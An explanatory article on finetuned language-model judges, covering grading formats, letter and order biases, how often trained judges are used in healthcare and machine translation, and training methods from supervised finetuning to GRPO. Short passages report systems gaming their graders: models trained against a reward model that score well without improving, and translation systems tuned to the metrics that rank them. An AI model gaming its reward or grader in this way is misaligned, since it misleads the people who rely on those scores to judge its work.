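# Finetuned language-model judges: why they are not more common and what limits their use

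## What is a finetuned judge?

A finetuned judge is a language model that developers have trained further to grade the output of other models. It might mark an answer as correct or incorrect, pick the better of two answers, or flag an answer as biased. The further training, called finetuning, uses many examples of one task to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Most automatic grading instead uses a prompted judge, which is a general model with grading instructions in its prompt and no change to its weights. The model that wrote the answers is called the generator. Papers also call judges graders, evaluators or autoraters.

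AI developers need judges because they compare and train models on far more answers than people could read. A specialised grader seems like an obvious thing to build, but in 2024 an AI safety researcher who had just had trouble with a prompted judge publicly asked why finetuned judges were so rare.

### Why free text needs a judge

A few lines of code can mark a test whose answers are all single letters. Free text is harder to mark because the same answer can take many forms. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) give the example of "2.00" and "2$", which mean the same thing but do not match as strings. They ran 36 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 15 standard tests, told each model to end with "Final answer" followed by its answer, and marked the results with a pattern-matching script. Llama-3 70B broke the format on more than 60% of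 the open-ended maths questions. Formatting also accounted for a good part of the ranking on the multiple-choice tests, where the script put Qwen-3 32B's accuracy about 24 points too low and its rank about 18 places too low.

Looser matching also causes errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. One of the questions is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer, which is the trusted answer given to the judge for comparison, is Wout Weghorst. A script that requires an exact match would fail a reply that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of the goals, but searching only for his name would pass the wrong answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst".

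Wei and colleagues used a prompted judge instead. They gave ChatGPT the question, the reference answer and the reply, along with definitions of three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. They read 300 of the graded replies themselves, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with ChatGPT's grade on two of them.

A finetuned judge can do the same job from the same three texts. The difference lies in where it gets its standard. Its developers collect thousands of questions, replies and reference answers, attach the right verdict to each, and train the model until its verdicts match. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran both versions of one very small model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on replies to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. With instructions alone the model gave the right verdict on 50.2% of replies, which a coin would have managed. After finetuning it reached 94.3%. Qwen-3 14B, a model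 more than twenty times the size, scored 98.6% with instructions and no finetuning at all. So finetuning turned a useless grader into a good one, and a larger model was better still without it. (The "right" verdicts came from another, bigger model, with which human markers agreed 97.5% of the time.)

Finetuned judges are older than ChatGPT. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) finetuned a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. They built this "GPT-judge" only to grade answers to *TruthfulQA*, their benchmark of 817 questions based on popular misconceptions. It agreed with human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training.

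### Forms of grading

In pointwise grading the judge sees one answer and scores it by itself, for example from 1 to 5, or as true or false. In pairwise grading it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the pairwise case as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Here Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two responses, C is an optional written explanation and V is the verdict. Reference-based grading adds a trusted answer to the input and can be used with either form.

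Pointwise and pairwise grading can contradict each other. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second in a side-by-side comparison. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. Which form to use depends on the criterion. Wolfe, in *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*, argues that pairwise grading suits matters of taste, where it is easier to decide which answer is better than how good each one is, and that pointwise grading suits factual accuracy, which is usually a yes-or-no property.

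Whether the judge has a reference answer changes its task more than whether it grades one answer or compares two. A judge with a reference has to recognise whether two texts say the same thing, but as Wolfe notes, a judge without one must be able to solve the task itself. A small model may well learn to compare texts and still be unable to check a proof, so a high score on reference-based grading is little evidence that a judge can grade without a reference.

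The terms "reward model" and "verifier" overlap with "judge". A reward model is a model whose scores are used to train another model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual kind as a language model finetuned on human preferences and converted to output a number. Other reward models write out an assessment before giving a preference. *RightDiff* (2026) calls these "generative reward models" and separates them from both prompted judges and reward models that output only a number. A finetuned judge whose verdicts are used in training is effectively a generative reward model. A verifier is a judge that decides whether an answer is correct, often by comparing it with a reference. *CompassVerifier* (2025) calls this objective judgment, in contrast to subjective judgment of usefulness or creativity. The three terms describe how a model is used more than how it is built,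 and all three can apply to the same model.

### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match trusted labels. It means little without knowing the mix of correct and incorrect answers being judged. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that passes all of them scores 90% but catches none of the ten errors.

Another weakness of pairwise judges is that their verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. Researchers therefore run each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. Suppose a judge grades ten pairs and is right in both orders on seven, in only one order on two, and in neither order on one. Its accuracy over the twenty verdicts is 16/20, or 80%, but its consistent accuracy is 7/10, or 70%. A judge that always picks the first answer has an accuracy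 of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow both calculations for JEV, a commercial decision model (a model that returns probabilities for fixed options and writes no text). On 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of mostly ordinary comparisons, JEV was right on 92.5% in a single order and 90.8% in both orders. The gap was wider on JudgeBench, whose 350 harder pairs each set a correct answer against a subtly wrong one: JEV was right on 78.6% in a single order and 74.0% in both.

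A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 75% of the verdicts it gives with 75% confidence should be right, and if far fewer are, the judge is overconfident. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV was right on 55.1% of the items where its confidence was below 60%, and on 97.8%, rather than 100%, of those where it reported full confidence. A user could still accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. GPT-5.4 was much worse calibrated on 200 general responses that came without a reference. It matched human labels 56% of the time, but its average confidence was 96%.

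A judge can also be perfectly calibrated and still make mistakes. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong.

### The 2024 post

The question of why finetuned judges are not more common comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In March 2024, Papadatos and Freedman described a faulty judge in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*. They wanted to study when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a human who is plainly mistaken, but they first had to establish that the model could tell who was mistaken. They later published *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) on the same subject.

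They used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight model, and about 10,000 snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. The prompt asked whether a snippet was negative or positive, offered "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and ended with an opening bracket so that the model would write a letter next. They compared the scores the model assigned to the two letters. The model classified 100% of the positive reviews and 15% of the negative ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 57.5%.

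The model might have preferred B because it favoured positive words or the last option it read. People have both biases, and the model had learned from human text. Papadatos and Freedman first swapped the meanings of the labels, making A positive and B negative. The model then leaned towards "negative", which ruled out a preference for positive words. Next, they printed option B above option A. A preference for the last option should have moved the model to A. It still chose B, though with less confidence, which showed that it was favouring the letter itself.

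Replacing A and B with P and N mostly fixed the problem. The model then classified 75% of positive reviews and 96% of negative reviews correctly, or 85.5% overall, with a milder bias in the opposite direction, toward negative. In the comments, a former exam tutor suggested that people who write tests make B the right answer too often, and recalled a state exam on which 38% of the answers were B, though this was a single exam remembered two decades later. Another commenter cited a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that found biases toward particular option letters across 20 language models, so the problem was not unique to Llama-2.

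Researchers still check for sensitivity to labels. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes showing the judge the same pair twice, labelled A and B the first time and 1 and 2 the second. Sensitivity to order also persists. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, found that verdicts stayed the same after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which used a panel of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, changing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The strongest prompted judges mostly no longer have this problem. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 changed its verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs. The test sets differ, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

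### The exchange and four explanations

In a comment on the post, an anonymous reader proposed fixing the bias by asking the model to double-check its answer, treating the answer it settles on most often as correct, and finetuning it to give that answer. Freedman suspected that the model would stick to its mistakes when double-checking, but suggested a simpler version. Since the dataset already contained the right answers, one could finetune directly on examples that triggered the B-bias. Wolfe describes an early precedent in which researchers finetuned the open model Vicuna-13B on 20,000 human votes between chatbot answers. This sharply reduced the model's preference for one position, but it still lagged behind GPT-4.

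Freedman named two obstacles: the extra training requires computing power, and developers of the latest models often do not let outsiders finetune them. Papadatos and Freedman had reduced the computing power needed for their own experiments by using best-of-N, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one that scores highest, instead of updating a whole model. But the obstacles "aren't insurmountable", Freedman wrote, "so I wonder why I haven't seen finetuned 'judges' more often."

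The reader then explained that they had meant something much broader, a model that checks every answer for any kind of error or bias, including legal briefs that cite case numbers and claims about websites. Under this proposal, several larger models could supply the training verdicts where no record of the truth existed. Such a model is very different from a film-review grader that doesn't favor the letter B. Correcting the grader's bias takes a few thousand labelled snippets, and the result only has to work on more snippets. A general checker has to handle subjects and errors absent from its training set, and no finite set of examples guarantees that it will. The reader also asked what else a 7-billion-parameter model would lose by learning to grade. If the model is used only for grading, losing a skill matters only where grading requires that skill, as it would with a legal brief.

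Access and cost are the first two explanations to test. Both assume that people would use finetuned judges if they could get them.

The third is poor transfer. A judge may do well on test data that resembles its training data (in-domain) but badly on data that does not (out-of-domain). Tan and colleagues, citing earlier work, warned in 2024 that finetuned judges often struggle with unfamiliar tasks, and Singh and colleagues measured drops in performance on unseen questions and on answers from newer generators. If such drops are large and general, cheaper training and open access would change little, because each new use would need a new judge.

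The fourth is that the alternatives are good enough. Papadatos and Freedman fixed most of their problem by changing two letters in a prompt. They also suggested adding a few worked examples, or varying the order and labels of the options so that any bias averages out. Neither requires changing the weights. A team that can get an acceptable grader this way, or by prompting a stronger model, has little reason to train one.

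All four explanations assume that finetuned judges are uncommon. Freedman was reporting an impression, and by 2025 Singh and colleagues called finetuning "an often preferred choice" over prompting the most advanced models.

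## How common are finetuned judges?

Most studies that use a judge as a tool for some other purpose prompt a general model, so Freedman's impression that finetuned judges are neglected holds for them. But trained graders are routine in a few fields, where people usually call them metrics, classifiers or reward models. Many papers also build finetuned judges, which may explain why Singh and colleagues considered the method popular.

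### Counts from healthcare

The best counts come from medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies in which a language model graded AI-generated medical text. GPT-family models were judges in 36 of the studies, and 27 used no other family. The review classed the judges as general-purpose in 43 studies and as adapted to medicine in the other six.

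Elsewhere, the same review lists 11 studies with supervised finetuning. This list and the list of six have only two studies in common because they cover different things. Two of the six "adapted" judges were general models with specialised prompts. One team asked the model to act as an expert, and another wrote instructions for radiology. The list of 11 includes studies that finetuned the model being judged. Bui and colleagues, for example, finetuned a model for health communication in Vietnamese, and a judge then preferred its answers in 89.5% of comparisons.

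Combining the lists and removing those three studies leaves 12 that may have used a trained judge, or about a quarter of the 49. The real number could be lower, because the review gives too little detail on one of the 12, a study of reports on cardiac well-being, to tell which model its team trained.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, covered 134 studies and recorded the techniques each one used for its judge. Prompt engineering appeared in 132 of them. Ten finetuned a judge, and five used distillation, which means training a small judge to copy the verdicts of a stronger one. A study could count under both finetuning and distillation, so at most 15 of the 134 (11%) trained a judge. All but seven of the studies date from 2025 or the first two months of 2026, so the low share reflects recent practice.

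OpenAI's models were judges in 90 of these studies, and Meta's open-weight Llama models in 25. So at least ten teams had a judge that they could have finetuned but didn't. The teams that did finetune one gained reproducible verdicts, lower running costs and a judge that could run inside a hospital, where privacy rules may forbid sending patient records to an outside company. According to Li, Li and colleagues, they gave up some agreement with the strongest models.

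Both reviews probably understate the use of trained graders. The larger one searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge" and "GPT as judge", and would have missed a paper that called its grader a classifier. Neither could count the graders that companies use privately. Li, Akhtar and colleagues think practical use of judges far exceeds what the literature records, and note that healthcare companies rarely disclose how they check their judges. The searches also ended too early to include most decision models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a public catalogue offered dozens of these by November 2026.

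### Benchmarks and laboratories

People who build benchmarks have mostly chosen prompted judges too. *MCPVerse* (2025) tests how well models use external tools, and MedHELM, a study in the smaller healthcare review, covers medical tasks. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives the automatic results of an annual translation competition. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes Tencent's own translation models.

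| Evaluation | Judge | Type |
|---|---|---|
| *MCPVerse* | QwQ-32B, checked against GPT-4o | Prompted |
| MedHELM | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3-70B as a panel | Prompted |
| *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* | Several trained metrics combined with general models | Both |
| *Hy-MT3* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-OSS-120B as a second measure | Prompted |

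MCPVerse used QwQ-32B as a judge without finetuning it, although the model's open weights would have allowed that. It compared QwQ-32B with GPT-4o and found that the choice of judge hardly changed the scores. GPT-5, for example, averaged 23.5% with GPT-4o as the judge and 23.4% with QwQ-32B.

Laboratories can finetune their own models, so they are a better test of whether access is the obstacle. Tencent finetuned models to translate, but graded them by prompting models from other companies. Its grading system, TransRubric, gives the judge a list of criteria and asks it to identify each error, state how serious it is and give a score from 0 to 100. Tencent compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. When the judges scored the same translation ten times, their scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points on average, against 15.6 points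 across the ten annotators. TransRubric also picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, even though the scores used to decide which was better were revised from the annotators' own. A trained judge might have done better, but Tencent's prompted judges were already more consistent than its annotators and about as accurate as the best of them.

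OpenAI also used a prompted judge for SimpleQA, and it made so few errors that finetuning could hardly have improved it. Two laboratories are a small sample, but lack of access is unlikely to explain their choices.

Developers can also download a finetuned judge for general use. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compared judges of many sizes, including Prometheus 2, an open model finetuned for grading, and concluded that most specialised models are too limited to be general-purpose judges. Prometheus 2 is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but the claim is consistent with teams choosing a general model when the task is new.

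### Machine translation

Translation is the clearest exception. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people score the output of many translation systems and invites teams to submit automatic graders that predict those scores. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 graders from participating teams and marks 18 of them as supervised, meaning they learned from human scores. At least one of the 18 seems to have used the scores to improve its prompt instead of its weights, but the proportion of finetuned graders is still far above the 11% in healthcare.

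COMET-22, an established metric, converts the source text, the translation and a human reference translation into lists of numbers and calculates a quality score from them. Its developers trained it mainly on human ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019. Google's newer MetricX-25 is built on the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, modified to output a score instead of text. Its developers finetuned it in two stages on WMT data from 2015 to 2023. The first stage used overall quality ratings, and the second mixed these with scores from annotators who mark individual errors, with one point generally deducted for a minor error and five for a major one.

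WMT needs these human scores anyway to rank the translation systems, so metric developers get years of labelled examples at little extra cost. The task also changes little from year to year, because the grader always receives a source text and a translation and returns a score. The same metric is useful to everyone who builds or sells translation software, so the effort of training it benefits many users.

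Even so, the trained metrics did not win in 2025. Lavie and colleagues tested how well the graders' rankings matched those from human scores. The system-level test compares rankings of whole translation systems, allowing for how certain each ordering is. The segment-level test compares rankings of different translations of the same passage. The table shows some of their results for the 14 language pairs that had reference translations, where higher is better.

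| Grader | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| MetricX-25 | Finetuned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Finetuned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| chrF | Counts shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |

GPT-4.1 was much better than the two trained metrics at ranking systems but worse at ranking individual translations. It would therefore have been the better choice for a company choosing a translation system, while a trained metric would have been better for flagging individual bad translations. However, chrF, a simple formula from 2015, beat both trained metrics at both levels. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it, though they had deliberately chosen harder and longer texts than in earlier years.

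The trained metrics did poorly partly because they were popular, and some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on the metrics that would later grade them. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test on a selection of systems to check for this effect. COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while the score of GEMBA-v2, a prompted version of GPT-4.1 mini, hardly changed. Developers can also tune systems to score well with prompted judges, so the organisers of the WMT25 competition combined both kinds of grader in their preliminary ranking. They also noted that trained metrics perform poorly on languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which few human scores exist.

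By 2026 prompted judges were ahead at both levels. WMT (2026) asked entrants to predict a new kind of human score, for which annotators assess several translations of a text together. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) entered GPT-5.4 with a prompt and no finetuning. While developing the prompt, they discarded every version that did no better than two trained metrics, CometKiwi-22 and xCOMET-XL. The final prompt asks only for a score, not a list of errors or a justification. They wrote the paper before the results were out and left open whether such a simple system could replace finetuning.

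The WMT26 results quoted in *Hy-MT3* suggest that prompted models can at least replace the older trained metrics. Averaged over the two levels, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830, COMET-22 scored 0.736 and a large version of xCOMET scored 0.681. On individual passages, Gemini scored 0.736 and COMET-22 scored 0.610, whereas GPT-4.1 had scored below COMET-22 the year before. WMT changed its measures between the two years, so the rankings can be compared but the scores can't. COMET-22 dates from 2022 and xCOMET from 2023, and a metric trained on a 2026 model might do much better. But someone would have to train that metric, while anyone who prompts a general model gets the improvement with the next release.

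### Moderation and training

A trained grader also suits content moderation. A platform's policy divides forbidden content into a fixed set of categories, and a classifier has to check every message against them, often before anyone sees it. At that volume, a small, fast model is much more practical than a large one. Meta, for example, finetuned Llama models to make Llama Guard, which labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Training examples can come from human moderators' past decisions or from a stronger model. One team in the larger healthcare review trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge on safety labels from GPT-4o-mini. But when the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong.

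Reward models are probably the most common trained judges. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and each one needs a score, so the reward model runs throughout training. Developers also collect human preferences to train the reward model. Verifiers such as CompassVerifier have a similar role when answers are either right or wrong. They compare each answer with a reference, which is much the same task in chemistry as in history, so a developer can use one verifier for many subjects. Some developers prompt a general model for these jobs instead. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe a method in which a language model's preferences replace human preferences.

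The same laboratory may therefore use a finetuned judge for rewards and a prompted one for the results it reports. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a model trained against a particular reward model will tend to score well on it whether or not its answers have improved, just as some translation systems did on the metrics they were tuned for.

### Why healthcare differs

The medical studies mostly lack the conditions that make training a judge worthwhile in these fields. Their judges grade diagnoses, discharge summaries, counselling sessions and many other kinds of text, and Li, Li and colleagues found eight broad types of criteria, from factual accuracy to empathy. A judge trained for one study would therefore often be of little use in another. Many of the studies also grade a single set of answers only once, so a cheaper judge would save little money.

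Labels are even scarcer. Thirteen of the 49 studies in the smaller review used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that involved 262 physicians, is a rare exception. Three doctors can check a sample of a prompted judge's verdicts in an afternoon, but they can't label the thousands of examples that a finetuned judge might need in that time.

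More labels would not always help, because clinicians often disagree. In MedHELM, agreement between clinicians was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a panel of three prompted models agreed with the clinicians at 0.47. When experts disagree that much, it is hard to show that a finetuned judge is better than the prompted panel.

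## How is a judge trained?

To train a judge, developers collect questions, sample answers from generators, obtain verdicts on the answers, choose an output format, train the model, and test it on held-out examples. A team training a judge for factual answers might ask a generator "What is the capital of Australia?" several times and get both "Canberra" and "Sydney". The question, the two answers and a verdict in favour of Canberra make up one training example.

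### Four early judges

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) chose four judges from 2023 to represent the method. All four started from Meta's LLaMA models or from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA adapted for conversation.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built *PandaLM* as a cheap way to compare chatbots that they had trained with different settings. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained judges of three sizes on varying amounts of data. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Auto-J, which does both pairwise and pointwise grading across 58 kinds of task. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built *Prometheus*, a judge that scores an answer against any rubric the user supplies.

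| Judge | Base model | Training examples | Source of verdicts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA | 300,000 pairs | GPT-3.5 | Better answer or tie, reason, reference answer |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna 7B, 13B and 33B | 100,000 pairs | GPT-4 | Two scores, then reasons |
| Auto-J | LLaMA-2-chat 13B | 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers | GPT-4, checked against human votes for the pairs | Critique with a verdict or rating |
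| Prometheus | Llama-2-chat 7B and 13B | 100,000 single answers | GPT-4 | Feedback, then a score from 1 to 5 |

More training data helps, but the base model matters at least as much. The 7B version of JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 75.9% of the time when trained on 3,500 examples and 83.7% when trained on 100,000. The 33B version reached 85.4% with only 3,500.

### Questions and answers

The questions used to train a judge should resemble those it will face in use. PandaLM took its questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Auto-J's came mostly from real users, with at most 100 pairs collected for each kind of task so that no kind would dominate. For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand, had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, and had it write 20 instructions for each.

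The answers should include the kinds of mistakes that generators really make, so Zhu and colleagues sampled answers from 11 open models. Kim and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a score and asked it to write an answer that deserved it. This produced exactly 20,000 answers for each score from 1 to 5, so their judge, Prometheus, could not do well by favouring a common score. But a deliberately bad answer may be obviously bad. A model asked to get Australia's capital wrong might write "Paris", which would teach the judge little about catching a more plausible mistake such as "Sydney".

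Singh and colleagues paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer from the same generator. If the two answers came from different generators, a judge could learn to recognise the better generator's style and ignore the content.

### Sources of verdicts

Human raters are the most direct source of training labels when the judge is supposed to predict what people prefer. The early Vicuna judge, for example, learned from 20,000 votes, and Wolfe notes that its developers simplified the task to predicting a win, loss or tie. But people are slow and often disagree. Wang and colleagues hired three trained annotators to label a test set for PandaLM, and kept only 1,000 of 2,500 pairs after discarding those on which the annotators diverged widely.

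A teacher model, which is a stronger model whose verdicts serve as training examples, can label far more pairs than people can and explain each verdict, but it makes mistakes. GPT-3.5 labelled PandaLM's training data, yet it agreed with the human annotators on only 63% of the test set, with three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie). Wang and colleagues removed some of its errors by asking for each verdict twice, with the answers swapped, and dropping the pair if the verdicts conflicted. This catches verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, but not factual errors. A teacher that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer the Sydney answer in both orders, so the false verdict stays in the training data.

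Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem. The team already knows that the capital is Canberra, so it can label both answers by comparing them with the known one. The same method works for maths problems with a known solution. Singh and colleagues used it on 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. But the method also passes a lucky guess that follows faulty reasoning, and it can't label tone, usefulness or most kinds of bias.

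Developers can combine these sources. For Auto-J's pairwise training data, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers that people had already voted on, and kept only the comparisons that matched the human vote. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, but the verdicts were effectively human, and Huang and colleagues classify them that way. This filtering also removed the pairs on which GPT-4 and people disagreed, which is a drawback because those pairs were probably harder than average.

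### Output format

A small model may not return a usable verdict until it has learned the output format. Before finetuning, Vicuna-13B failed on 77% of JudgeLM's test questions, often because it did not produce a pair of scores. The finetuned versions never failed in this way. Some of a small judge's improvement therefore comes from learning the format, which a larger model can follow from instructions.

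For the Australia question, the target output might be "Canberra is the capital, so the first answer is correct. Verdict: 1". The team can also add a copy of the example with the answers swapped and the verdict changed to 2. In a test with 3,500 training examples, this kind of swapping raised the share of pairs that JudgeLM judged the same way in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%.

Zhu and colleagues had their judge write the scores before the reasons, so that a user who only wants scores can stop the model early. When they reversed the order, agreement with GPT-4 barely changed (75.9% with scores first, 75.5% with reasons first), but the judge's bias towards the first answer fell by about two thirds.

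The input format used in training also matters. When given reference answers, a version of JudgeLM trained without them agreed with GPT-4 73.1% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a version trained with them. Randomly omitting the reference from some training examples produced a judge that worked well with or without references.

When Auto-J's training inputs included the grading criteria, it often just paraphrased them. Li and colleagues therefore showed the criteria to GPT-4 but removed them from Auto-J's input, so Auto-J had to learn them from GPT-4's critiques.

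### Supervised finetuning

Supervised finetuning trains the judge to reproduce a correct output. Let x be the input (the question and both answers) and y⁺ the correct output, which consists of a series of tokens, or pieces of text. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ⁺ | x, y⁺₍<t₎)

Here π is the probability that the judge assigns to each correct token, given the input and the correct tokens before it. If the correct verdict is "1" and the judge gives it a probability of 60%, that token adds 0.51 to the loss. At 95%, it adds 0.05. Auto-J's developers calculated the loss on the output alone, so that the judge would learn to write verdicts rather than questions and answers.

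Every token counts equally in this sum. If the explanation has 99 tokens and the verdict has one, most of the training signal concerns the wording of the explanation. The training data also contains only correct judgments, with no examples of plausible but wrong ones.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds the wrong judgments. Singh and colleagues had a teacher model write judgments of each pair, then used the known verdict to sort them into correct ones, y⁺, and incorrect ones, y⁻. In the Australia example, y⁻ might argue that the capital must be Sydney because it is so well known. The usual loss is

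L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

π₀ is a frozen copy of the judge from before this stage, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the judge moves from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the judge becomes more likely than before to write the correct judgment and less likely to write the incorrect one. At the start the judge and its copy are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes y⁺ ten times likelier and y⁻ ten times less likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

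The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even while both judgments become less likely. Adding the supervised loss counteracts this, and Singh and colleagues tested each method alone and the two combined. Neither method checks the teacher's explanation, so a judgment that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning still counts as y⁺.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

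Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no explanations from a teacher. The judge writes its own judgments, and a program checks the verdict V against the known one, V*:

r = 1 if V = V*, and r = 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. In one common method, GRPO, the judge writes a group of judgments for the same input, and each receives an "advantage" that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

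Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the judge writes four judgments of the Australia pair, and three of them choose Canberra. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and the incorrect one has −1.73. Training then makes the correct judgments more likely and the incorrect one less likely. If all four received the same reward, every advantage would be zero, so pairs that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing to training.

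The quantity to maximise is the average over the group of

min( ρⱼAⱼ, clip(ρⱼ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aⱼ )

where ρⱼ is the judgment's new probability divided by its old one. In practice, developers calculate this ratio token by token. The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive for a very large change in one step. The basic reward covers only the verdict, so the judge is free to find reasoning that works better than the teacher's, but also to reach correct verdicts for bad reasons.

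### Classification heads

A judge doesn't have to write anything. Developers can replace the layer that produces words with a "classification head", which converts the model's internal summary of the input, a list of numbers h, into a score:

s = w·h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. For pairs of answers, the usual loss is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ is the score of the better answer and s⁻ is the score of the worse one. If Canberra scores 2 and Sydney scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13. Reward models commonly use this loss.

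Huang and colleagues compared the two designs by training one version of Vicuna to write verdicts and another to output them through a head. They also trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that reads text but does not generate it. On JudgeLM's test set, the Vicuna that writes verdicts scored 82.4%, the one with a head 82.2%, and DeBERTa 81.3%. On Auto-J's test set, the two Vicuna versions scored 47.6% and 46.8%, but DeBERTa scored only 31.7%.

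Huang and colleagues concluded that a finetuned judge is in effect a classifier for the task it was trained on. This would help explain why the four early judges did poorly on one another's tests. A head is faster and almost as accurate on familiar material, but it doesn't give reasons that the user can check.

### Reasoning judges

From 2025, developers used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. JudgeLRM used only reinforcement learning. Think-J first learned from examples of good reasoning, and CompassJudger-2 also combined supervised and reinforcement learning. J1 used rewards based on whether its verdicts held up when the order of the answers was reversed. As of August 2026, its developers had not released the code or the weights.

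In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these judges alongside general models and their own judge, built on Qwen3-14B. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle differences in content.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 78.8 | 65.7 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Judge | 76.3 | 66.5 |
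| CompassJudger-2-7B | Judge | 89.2 | 75.3 |
| Think-J-32B | Judge | 90.5 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General, trained to reason | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | General, base of JudgePanel | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| JudgePanel-14B | Judge | 91.3 | 87.5 |

JudgeLRM did no better overall than a general model of the same size, while CompassJudger-2 was about ten points ahead of that model on both tests. DeepSeek-R1-70B, which had no special training as a judge, beat every judge except JudgePanel on RM-Bench, though it is much larger than most of them. Qian and colleagues ran these tests to show the value of their own judge, and the developers of the other judges might have got better results with different settings.

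JudgePanel learned from discussions between strong models. Several models graded each pair separately, discussed it if they disagreed, and passed it to a final judge if they still could not agree. Qian and colleagues began with 20,000 pairs that people had voted on and kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human vote. They then trained one small model to write every part of the discussion. For the Australia question, it might write two opinions for Canberra and one for Sydney, a short exchange about which city is the seat of government, and a final verdict.

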